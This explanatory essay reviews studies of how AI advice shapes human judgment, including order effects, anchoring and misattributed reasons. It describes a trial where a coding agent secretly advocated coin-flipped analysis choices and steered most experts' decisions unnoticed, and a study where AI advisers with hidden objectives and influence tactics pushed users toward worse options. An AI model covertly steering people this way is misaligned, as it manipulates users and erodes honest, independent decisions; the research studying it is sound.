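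Professionals may have a different problem. In a simple model, a perfect reasoner whose information is independent of the AI's would give a weight of 1 to both the AI and their own judgment. The fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6, while radiologists in an earlier experiment gave the AI 0.26 and themselves 0.87. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. Radiologists' choices are harder to judge in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined cases in which radiologists had diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, against the AI's prediction. In 54% of the follow-up scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have worked.

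The fact-checkers also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. This looks mostly sensible, because checking is least likely to change the answer when a well-calibrated AI is certain, and the reduced effort did little overall to lower the quality of their own judgments.

As AI improves, people lose more accuracy by giving its answers too little weight. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements. They estimate that people who made the final decision after seeing its probabilities would get 83.0% right, if they responded as participants had to GPT-4o's probabilities.

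### What changing the order can show

People can give an AI's answer too little weight even when seeing it has contaminated their own judgment. Koehler and Beauregard suggest that this contamination might improve accuracy by offsetting people's tendency to favour their own opinions. Measuring how closely people follow an AI, or how accurate they are, therefore won't show whether they underweighted its answer, had their judgment contaminated by it, or both.

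An experiment can help distinguish bias from sensible use of information by changing only whether people see the AI's answer before or after making their own judgment. Both groups eventually receive the same information from the same AI, so if they were only weighing that information, they should reach the same final answers on average. If they don't, something besides deference is involved, such as adjusting too little from a starting answer, looking for confirming evidence or saving effort. Collins's objection about the 85% claim wouldn't apply, since both groups would have heard the same claim.

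Comparing the two groups still isn't a clean test, because giving an answer first can itself affect people's later judgments. Koehler and Beauregard's students may have been less confident in the other student's guess partly because they had already committed to a different one. Answering first also makes people search their memories, so the judgment-first group may have thought of evidence that the AI-first group never considered.

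In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants saw a high or low anchor either before or after some background information, then gave a single estimate. On average, the distance between the estimate and the anchor was 51% of the distance between the truth and the anchor when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came after the background information. The anchor influenced estimates more when people saw it first, even though no one had an earlier answer to defend. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the paper reports it as 0.52 standard deviations but its means and spreads imply nearly 0.8. An experiment could use the same design with an AI's recommendation in place of the anchor.

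## Do people keep their own reasons after seeing the AI's?

Most of the experiments described so far recorded what people answered, but not why. That may be enough when an answer is either right or wrong. But the bakery owner will need her reasons again when the rent goes up, and her business partner is relying on them now. She could lose them in three ways, and detecting each one takes a different kind of evidence.

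### Never formed, replaced or misattributed

In the original example, she never came to worry about the baker. To show that this happens, researchers need a comparison group that makes the same decision without an AI. If that group often mentions staffing and people with the AI rarely do, some people with the AI must not have thought of it. For a single person, the evidence would be that she could give no reasons when asked just before opening the chat.

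Suppose instead that she had worried about the baker all week, but a month later she gives only the chatbot's reasons, which have replaced her own. To detect this, researchers would need a record of her reasons from before she saw the chatbot's, to compare with her later account. They would also need to check that nothing had settled the worry in between, such as the baker deciding to stay.

Or she might say she signed because of the busy street, and sincerely believe she thought of that reason herself. To show that people misattribute reasons, researchers have to know what influenced them, which they can do by randomly assigning what the AI tells each person. If people's decisions follow the AI and nearly all of them say it made no difference, many must be mistaken. Misattribution has the most evidence of the three, probably because researchers can study it without knowing what people thought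 beforehand.

Most of the evidence about people never forming their own reasons is indirect. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step work, to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less so they could break the task into parts and check the agent's work. This pattern could arise because people hand over a task before thinking it through, or because people who know less to begin with delegate more.

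### A trial in which a coin chose the AI's opinion

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom* (October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that works out what a programme or treatment causes. The trial recorded both their decisions and their reasons. Anthropic, which ran the trial, says in its summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that it tested the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

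The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that had offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it, and had decided that it should raise productivity by about 3 to 4%. It hadn't said how to measure productivity. Each analyst therefore had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation, and both options were defensible each time. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

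- what to measure: crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost
- how to compare farms: by how much enrolled and unenrolled farms changed over time (a method called difference-in-differences), or by their levels after adjusting for other differences
- which farms to cover: only those enrolled, or the whole membership
- how to weight them: equally, or by how much they produce

Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold, according to a detailed account of the trial by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

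The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip the analysts didn't know about decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view and make the best honest case for it. It was forbidden to lie or falsify data, and could change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that view.

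Analysts went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The rate ranged from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for what to measure. Analysts therefore chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent argued for it and about 14% of the time when it argued for the alternative. This difference of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83) is the researchers' main estimate of the agent's effect, and it means that the coin determined the analyst's choice roughly seven times in ten.

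A fifth coin flip set the agent's view on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when the agent was against it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By this stage, however, the analysts' earlier choices had strongly influenced their estimates. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

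### The reasons the analysts gave

Afterwards, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their choices accurately, but 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

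People who repeat the agent's argument may still have had reasons of their own. Anyone defending difference-in-differences is likely to say that it removes permanent differences between farms, such as better soil, whether or not an agent has just said so. Another 11 analysts did the task without the agent, too few to show reliably how often people come up with the same arguments unaided. The nearly verbatim answers are harder to explain as people's own reasoning.

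Leaving the agent out of an explanation is also weaker evidence of misattribution than it first appears, because the questionnaire asked why one option was better than another, and "the agent recommended it" is a poor answer. Someone who had learned the same argument from a textbook probably wouldn't mention the textbook. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

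Analysts rated their ownership of the final recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was smallest. An analyst could correctly believe she had made the recommendation herself without realising how much the agent had shaped the estimate she was interpreting. Analysts' confidence didn't indicate how much the agent had influenced them either. On a 100-point scale, those who followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

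In earlier studies, pathologists and radiologists with more experience relied less on an AI. In this trial, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on it. With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. Experience may also have helped less in this trial, where neither option was wrong, than in radiology, where people can learn to recognise a wrong rating.

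The agent was instructed to advocate, which probably made it more influential than an ordinary assistant that lays out both options. KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) says the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it. But an agent without such instructions isn't neutral. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned preferences made the same five choices in 91% of runs.

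The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. KIberblick reports that the researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had begun. Registering a plan in advance keeps researchers from picking the analysis with the most striking result. Such picking is unlikely to have produced an effect of 72 points, so the late registration is a bigger problem for the trial's smaller and less certain findings.

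### Analysts who had already taken a side

On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and the researchers suspect that many analysts had no opinion yet. On 39% of the choices, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They may never have formed their own reasons, or they may have had a view and not mentioned it.

In 38 cases, analysts expressed a preference before the agent did. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then asked the agent to carry it out. The agent wrote the code but recommended changing two of the plan's choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

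Analysts who had already taken a side went against the agent 40% of the time when it disagreed with them, while 14% of all choices went against the agent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 14% includes choices where the agent happened to favour what the analyst would have chosen anyway. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so it should have agreed with about half of the early preferences. If it did, analysts who had taken a side chose the agent's option roughly three-quarters of the time (the average of 60% when it disagreed and 94% when it agreed), compared with 86% across all choices. This gap is much smaller than the one between 40% and 14%, and it rests on 38 cases.

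The trial can't show that taking a side first caused even this smaller difference, because analysts weren't randomly assigned to do so. Those who took a side early may have been more confident, or may have done so only when the choice seemed obvious, and either could explain why they followed the agent less. The trial does show that the agent's disagreement made people switch, because a coin flip determined whether it would disagree.

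The trial also didn't test a prior record. Stating a preference in the middle of a conversation is much less than writing down a decision, the reasons for it and what would reverse it. The analyst with the written plan came closest to doing that, and still gave way. So a plan doesn't always protect someone's first choices, but one case can't show whether plans help on average. The agent's arguments may also have justified the change, but it's hard for anyone, including the analyst, to tell without a note of what would have.

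### Misjudging what influenced a decision

People misjudged what influenced them before chatbots existed. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents and students to value a house they had toured. Everyone received the same thick packet of information, but the researchers varied the listing price in it. In one experiment, estate agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, while those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The gap between the agents' average valuations was 41% of the gap between the listing prices, compared with 48% for students.

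The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them. The estate agents, who had an average of seven to nine years of experience, largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment, according to The Transmitter. The features were the same whichever price the agents saw, so they can't explain why the valuations differed. The agents had seen those features and may well have thought about them, though, so their reasons were not necessarily invented.

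People will also explain choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why, but in some rounds used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants noticed the swap immediately only 13% of the time. One man said he had chosen the woman in the photograph partly because he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers call this failure to notice the swap choice blindness.

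The effect also occurs with moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper form. The form was designed to reverse the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings unchanged. When participants reread the statements aloud and explained their ratings, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed positions, and many argued for it.

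Neither experiment involved advice, and both relied on a trick that isn't part of using a chatbot. The bakery owner, for example, did sign her lease. But the experiments show that people can give fluent, specific reasons for a choice that those reasons could not have led to. An analyst's clear explanation for choosing a method is therefore weak evidence that she had that reason when she chose it.

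*ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023), tested whether people mistake a chatbot's influence for their own judgment. Each of 767 Americans read a statement by ChatGPT that argued either for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then judged whether the sacrifice was right. Their judgments tended to follow the argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without reading it.

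Many of them were probably right, since plenty of people would have agreed with the statement anyway. But the answers people thought they would have given without advice also leaned towards whichever argument they had read. Random assignment should have made the two groups' original views similar, so some participants must have been wrong about their own. Koehler and Beauregard's students made the same mistake about historical dates. In both cases, asking people afterwards did not recover the opinion they would have formed alone.

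People can also fail to notice which way advice pushes them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated options for ordinary financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI. Two of the AI advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and one of them also used established influence tactics. In the financial decisions, these advisers increased the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points, even though everyone had already rated the options. Yet 86.8% of people in those decisions called the adviser without the tactics helpful, and 78.9% said the same of the one with them. The figure for a neutral adviser was 97.5%, so some people evidently noticed a problem with the other two, but most did not.

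A writing experiment gives a more reassuring picture. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to judge a character's decision to wait for an old friend in a short story by O. Henry, and to rewrite the story's final scene. Each person saw an AI suggestion for only one of the tasks. The suggestion was a complete answer for the judgment task and an outline for the rewrite. Welzel and Vincent compared every text with the AI's suggestion for that task. The texts by people who hadn't seen the suggestion showed how much overlap to expect just from writing about the same story.

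In the task with the complete answer, people who saw it used somewhat more of its vocabulary. The share of all distinct words in the two texts that appeared in both rose from 0.104 to 0.128. Their sentence structure and emotional tone also moved closer to the AI's, but their overall meaning showed no clear change. In the task with the outline, only the tone moved measurably closer. Welzel and Vincent describe the effects of the complete answer as large relative to the normal variation between texts, and those of the outline as smaller. But their analysis was exploratory, and the tasks differed in more than the form of the suggestion.

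The suggestion therefore affected people's answers even when they didn't copy it, but 37 of the 47 said they had used it, and 28 said they would have answered differently without it. They may have acknowledged this because Welzel and Vincent asked directly about the suggestion, while the questionnaire in the Anthropic trial asked analysts to defend their choices. Participants also saw the suggestion in its own panel while they wrote. The analysts heard the agent's arguments during about an hour of work together, which may have made it harder to remember who had said what.

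### Is this just learning?

People get most of their good arguments from someone else. If the bakery owner changes her mind because she learns from the chatbot that her ovens have spare capacity worth using, she has gained a reason. On this view, the analysts who repeated the agent's arguments were learning as good students do. Welzel and Vincent likewise don't treat adopting an AI's text as harmful in itself, but they are concerned when people don't realise how far it has shaped their writing, when it defeats the purpose of the task, or when the text misrepresents what its author thinks.

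The trial supports part of this reply, that people can adopt an AI's reasons and do better work. Blind reviewers found serious errors in the work of 3 of the 50 analysts who used the agent and 6 of the 11 who worked without it. Those with the agent also finished faster, in a median of 65 minutes rather than 90. The 11 had apparently chosen to work without it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap in errors is large.

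But the analysts weren't simply learning which option was better. Two analysts whose coin flips came out differently could each hear accurate, relevant arguments, choose opposite methods and give their boards opposite advice from the same data. Each would have learned something true about one option, but not how it compared with the other. Hearing the best case for each option would have helped, and Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should provide it.

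The analysts didn't know about the coin. They could reasonably assume that the agent had compared both options before recommending one, so deferring to it may have been sensible. But if they deferred, their real reason was that they trusted the agent's judgment that the option was better, and the argument they wrote down was only part of the explanation. A board that reads only that argument can't tell how far the recommendation depends on trusting the agent, so it has no reason to ask whether that trust is justified.

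One way to distinguish learning from repetition is to change the facts. Difference-in-differences works only if enrolled and unenrolled farms would have changed at the same rate without the advisory service. Suppose the board discovers that the enrolled farms were already improving faster before they joined. An analyst who understood the argument for the method would see that it no longer holds, while one who had only picked up the wording might keep defending it. The questionnaire couldn't tell them apart, because both could write a good justification. Similarly, before Turner puts his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how other choices might change the conclusion.

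The bakery owner's rent goes up in the second year of her lease. If she learned from the chatbot that the shop is viable because its opening rent is low, the increase should make her reconsider. But if she only repeated what the chatbot told her about the rent, she may not notice that one of her main reasons for signing no longer holds.

Even analysts who pass this test may have lost the independence that the board wanted. The board might ask a second analyst to check the first. If both use the same agent, and the agent makes the same choices in 91% of runs, the board can learn little from their agreement about whether another competent person would have reached the same conclusion.

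## Does answering first lead to better decisions?

In the Anthropic trial, the analysts chose whether to take a side before the agent did, so the trial couldn't show whether taking a side first protects people's judgment. Other researchers have randomly assigned people to make a judgment before or after seeing the AI's answer and compared their decisions.

A fair test compares the final decisions of people who did and didn't answer first, after both groups have seen the same advice. An AI's mistake can't affect an answer someone gave before seeing it, but that person may still abandon their answer afterwards. The results for correct and incorrect advice also need to be analyzed separately. If answering first just makes people less responsive to advice, it will help them when the AI is wrong and hurt them when it is right, so its overall value will depend on how often the AI is right.

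### Early experiments

Later researchers usually start from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it with one that had less. According to a summary in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), when the AI was wrong, people who had answered first did better and followed it less often than people who saw its answer first. The AI still influenced both groups to some extent.

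In 2019, Green and Chen asked people to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial, and varied when people saw an algorithm's estimate. Those who gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate, but only by a small margin.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments together with the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The answer counted as correct was the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists, so the results are most trustworthy for the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree. On those findings, the radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the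 AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%.

With so few participants, neither difference is reliable, but both are in the direction we would expect if answering first makes people less responsive to advice. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 assessments, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They were right 90% of the time across all findings, compared with 91% for the other group.

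### A large gain when the advice is wrong

The clearest evidence for answering first comes from Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Yan randomly divided 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university into three groups of 80. They read 12 short classroom scenarios, and for each one chose one of four teaching plans and one of four rationales for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of a panel of seven experts, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

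One group answered, read an AI recommendation, and answered again. Another group read the recommendation before answering, and could then reread the scenario and change their answer. The third group worked without AI. Each participant with AI saw six recommendations that matched the experts' answer and six that contained a plausible mistake. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke up in class but took notes, finished the work and joined in when the class used other formats. The misleading recommendation treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on pupils at random.

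When the advice was misleading, the judgment-first group got 53.5% of final answers right, compared with 37.3% for the AI-first group. After adjusting for people's scores on six scenarios before the experiment, Yan estimates that answering first multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.91 (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). The judgment-first group copied both parts of the misleading recommendation 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the AI-first group. Answering first improved people's choice of plan and also their choice of rationale, at least when they could pick the rationale from a list.

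When the advice was good, 65.2% of final answers were correct in the judgment-first group and 66.2% in the AI-first group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.60 to 1.13, so answering first could still reduce accuracy considerably. Yan warns against reading the result as proof that the two orders are equally good.

Comparing both AI groups with people who worked alone helps explain the gain. After adjustment for differences between the scenarios, people who saw misleading advice first did clearly worse than people working alone, while those who answered before seeing it did about as well. When the advice was good, both AI groups did better than people working alone. In this experiment, answering first seems to have prevented most of the harm of bad advice while preserving most of the benefit of good advice.

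Some of the judgment-first group's changes of mind didn't come from following the advice. In this group, 10.3% of answers went from right to wrong after misleading advice, and 19.5% went from wrong to right after good advice. If these had been the only changes between right and wrong, 63.8% of first answers would have been right before misleading advice and 45.7% before good advice. The two figures should be close, because people gave their first answers before seeing any advice, and each scenario came with good advice for about half of the group and misleading advice for the rest. The 18-point gap means that many people must have corrected a mistake after misleading advice or abandoned a correct answer after good advice. Corrections after misleading advice would suggest that a second look is useful whatever the AI recommends. But the AI-first group also got a second look, so this can't fully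 explain why the judgment-first group did better.

Yan used drafts by GPT-4 to write misleading recommendations for the scenarios that would be convincing, and the panel that set the correct answers also reviewed the recommendations. An AI's real mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. Yan didn't register the analysis in advance and excluded 12 AI-group participants for failing an attention check or answering too fast. Including them barely changed the result (an odds ratio of 1.81), so the exclusions are not a serious concern. The main doubt is whether the result holds for other tasks.

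### When a good first answer doesn't last

Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments that imitate a common use of AI in public offices, where the system gives an assessment and an official confirms or changes it. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three defendants after reading seven witness statements per case. A supposed AI then rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

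The AI-first group first confirmed or changed the AI's rating, then gave their own judgment without the rating on the screen. The judgment-first group did these steps in reverse. In the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of the judgment-first group gave the right answer when judging on their own, compared with 36.8% of the AI-first group. But the judgment-first group had not yet seen the AI's rating, so this 29-point difference shows how much seeing the rating hurt accuracy. It doesn't show that answering first protects people from a rating they see later.

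Judging first gave participants little protection against the AI's error. After the judgment-first group saw the AI's wrong rating, the share who were right fell to 43.2%. In the AI-first group, 34.2% were right at the same step, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Only 10 of the 74 people in the judgment-first group and 15 of the 76 in the AI-first group adopted the AI's wrong rating. Most of the other mistakes were ratings of medium probability of guilt, the third option. After seeing the AI's rating, 32 people in the judgment-first group gave this answer, as many as gave the right one. The AI had made them less sure of what the witnesses' statements plainly indicated. Counting only how often people follow wrong advice would leave out this effect.

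The second experiment was preregistered and had 260 participants and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. Participants now gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high). When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people averaged 18 if they had not yet seen the AI's rating and 28 if they had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. As in the first experiment, the advantage of judging first disappeared once everyone had seen the rating. By then, 31.3% of the judgment-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group were right in all three cases the AI got wrong.

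Good advice seemed to help in the first experiment. Of the people who had already seen the AI's correct ratings, 63.2% judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of people who had not. In the second experiment, which used clearer witness statements, the two groups did not reliably differ. Both comparisons are again between people who had seen the AI's rating and people who hadn't, so they can't show whether answering first makes people reject good advice.

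Answering first protected the trainee teachers but not the people judging defendants, possibly because the teachers had to choose a rationale as well as a plan, which gave them something to check the AI's recommendation against. The people judging defendants recorded only a rating. Another possible reason is that the final step asked the judgment-first group to confirm or change the AI's rating, which made the AI's answer the default even though they had already given their own. The experiments differed in too many other ways to tell whether either explanation is right.

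### Showing advice only when it disagrees

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people in Germany decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The experiments used a real AI, which was right about 92.5% of the pairs. Compared with showing the AI's answer alongside the photographs, none of the alternatives reliably improved people's overall accuracy.

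In the first two experiments, people didn't have to answer before seeing the AI's answer. In one, 80 people could request the AI's answer, and did so for 27% of the face pairs. When the AI was right, they were slightly less accurate than when its answer was always shown, mostly because they often made mistakes without requesting it. In the other, 77 people always saw the AI's answer but could request a score for how similar the faces were. They tended to request the score when they doubted the answer, and then followed the answer less, whether or not it was right.

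Only the third experiment required participants to answer first. Its 86 participants judged some pairs alone and others while seeing the AI's answer. For the remaining pairs, they answered first, and the AI's answer appeared only if it disagreed with theirs. This differs slightly from the usual judgment-first order, in which people see the AI's answer either way. Participants knew the rule, so when no answer appeared, they could tell that the AI agreed with them.

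When the AI was right, people who answered first ended up right about 95.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% when they saw the AI's answer from the start. When the AI was wrong, they were right about 62% of the time, compared with 72%. Both differences were statistically significant, and both were in the opposite direction to those for the trainee teachers and the veterinary radiologists. Overall, 93.2% of decisions were right when people answered first and 92.3% when they saw the AI's answer from the start, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

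Answering first did poorly when the AI was wrong, which Kokje and colleagues attribute to people whose first answer was the same mistake. These people saw no disagreement, so nothing prompted them to reconsider. When the researchers excluded these cases, answering first looked better than seeing the AI's answer from the start. But this comparison is unfair, because some people who saw the AI's answer from the start would also have made the same mistake unaided, and they weren't excluded.

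On the pairs that the AI got wrong, people who answered first were right about 74% of the time before they saw any advice, but only 62% of the time after the AI contradicted them. People who saw the AI's wrong answer from the start were right 72% of the time. In this experiment, being contradicted after answering seems to have done more harm than seeing the wrong answer from the start, although each participant saw only about three of the AI's mistakes in each condition.

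Even so, people were selective, accepting the AI's correction 59% of the time when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. This made them slightly more accurate than if they had always accepted it, which would have matched the AI's own accuracy of 92.5%. But they kept their wrong answers in the other 41% of cases where the AI correctly contradicted them, and Kokje and colleagues warn that delaying advice can therefore make people ignore good advice. As a share of all decisions, however, people rejected right answers from the AI less often when they answered first (4.0%) than when they saw the AI's answers from the start (5.6%). The warning fits the first experiment better, where people missed good advice because they never asked for it.

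### Doctors working with a capable AI

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps. Some doctors consulted a specially instructed version of GPT-4 from the start. Others first worked with ordinary resources such as medical websites, then gave the AI both the case and their answers. The AI gave its own analysis, compared it with theirs and criticised both. The doctors could then revise their answers.

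Doctors who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. After adjustment, doctors who consulted the AI first scored three points higher than those who answered first, with a confidence interval from about two points lower to eight points higher. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several secondary results, and the test treated cases from the same doctor as unrelated.

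The researchers did not plant mistakes in the AI's answers or report results separately for its good and bad advice, so the trial can't show whether answering first protects doctors from an AI's mistakes. It does show that when the AI usually does better than the doctor, answering first helps little and may make decisions worse. In the judgment-first group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the AI and fell in 12.

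Answering first also changed the advice doctors got from the AI. The instructions told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it often didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had seen them. When it had not seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three diagnoses that another doctor had given for the same case only 3% of the time. The doctors who answered first therefore got a less independent second opinion, which might explain part of the difference between the groups. Someone who wants to answer first can avoid this problem by writing their answer where the AI won't see it. If the bakery owner pastes "I'm planning to refuse" into the chat, the chatbot's agreement will be weaker evidence that refusing is right.

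Introzzi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people improved by similar amounts and relied on the AI's estimate to a similar degree whether they answered before seeing it or saw it from the start.

### Practice without the AI

Working unaided for a while before switching to an AI might also protect people's judgment, if it teaches them what a correct answer looks like. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a simple task. Participants saw images of supposed tissue samples with dark and light cells, and learned that a sample was diseased if, for example, most of its cells were dark. An imaginary AI mislabelled every sample with 40% dark cells and labelled the rest correctly. People working alone rarely made mistakes, so correct advice could do little to improve their accuracy.

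In the second experiment, with 199 people, those who saw the AI's answers first misclassified 35% of the samples that the AI always got wrong, while those working alone misclassified 6%. The effect persisted after the researchers took the AI away. People who had used it still misclassified 18% of these samples, compared with 5% for the other group, and they also tended to make the same mistake as the AI on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

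The third experiment had 197 participants. Half of them worked alone on 40 samples and then had the AI for 40 more, while the other half did the reverse. On the samples that the AI always got wrong, the error rates were:

| | First 40 samples | Next 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |

Practising alone didn't measurably protect people from the AI's mistakes. They classified almost all of the samples correctly on their own, but then followed the AI's mistakes as often as people who had never tried the task without it. Most participants in this experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes. People who started alone still made fewer errors overall, because the AI couldn't affect their answers for the samples they had already classified.

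Nobody answered a question and then saw the AI's answer to it, so this didn't test the judgment-first order. It does suggest that people can't rely on general skill to keep their judgment independent. The bakery owner may have assessed many leases without help, but she may still not assess this one independently if she reads the chatbot's recommendation first.

Yan also tested for lasting effects by giving the trainee teachers six new scenarios without AI about two weeks later. The judgment-first group got 47.2% right, the AI-first group 40.8%, and the group that had never had AI 45.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, and 30 people didn't return, so it isn't clear whether the order had any lasting effect.

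### How accurate the AI has to be

Suppose that answering first raises the share of correct final decisions by *g* percentage points when the AI is wrong, and lowers it by *l* points when the AI is right. If a share *a* of the AI's answers are right, the average change is

$$g(1-a) - l\,a$$

This is positive, so that answering first pays, only while

$$a < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

If answering first raises people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right, the two effects cancel out when the AI is right 80% of the time (20/25). If the AI is right 90% of the time, then over 100 decisions, answering first prevents an average of 2 mistakes on the 10 the AI gets wrong and causes an average of 4.5 on the 90 it gets right.

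The AI in the face-matching experiments was right 92.5% of the time, or about 12 times as often as it was wrong. For answering first to improve overall accuracy with such an AI, the gain in people's accuracy when the AI is wrong has to be more than 12 times the loss when it is right. At 98% accuracy, the gain has to be more than 49 times the loss. The possible benefit also shrinks as AI improves. Even if answering first did no harm when the AI was right, a 16-point gain on its mistakes would add only 1.2 points to overall accuracy at 92.5%.

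The trainee teachers' results give a gain of 16.2 points and a loss of 1.0, so the break-even accuracy is 16.2/17.2, or about 94%. But the loss is very uncertain. The 1.0 is the unadjusted difference between the groups. Yan's adjusted odds ratio of 0.82 corresponds to a loss of roughly 4.5 points, which would lower the break-even accuracy to about 78%. At the bottom of its confidence interval, the loss is about 12 points and the break-even accuracy about 57%. At the top, answering first would help slightly even with good advice, so it would help overall however accurate the AI was.

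With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same experiment is therefore consistent with answering first improving accuracy by 0.7 points, if the loss is 1.0 point, or reducing it by about 2.4, if the loss is 4.5. With an accurate AI, the result depends more on the size of the loss than on the gain.

For the veterinary radiologists, answering first gained 4 points when the AI was wrong and lost 2 when it was right, so the break-even accuracy was 67%. Their AI was right about 94% of the time across all findings, which fits with the slightly better overall result for those who saw its assessments from the start. In the third face-matching experiment, the pattern was reversed. Answering first helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so it would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that was right more than about 85% of the time. No single pair of values for *g* and *l* applies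 to every decision.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If following wrong advice is *k* times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the break-even accuracy rises to *kg*/(*kg* + *l*). With a gain of 20 points, a loss of 5 points and *k* = 3, the break-even accuracy is 60/65, or about 92%. Signing a bad lease might well cost the bakery owner more than missing a good one, which would be a reason to answer first if the chatbot tends to recommend signing.

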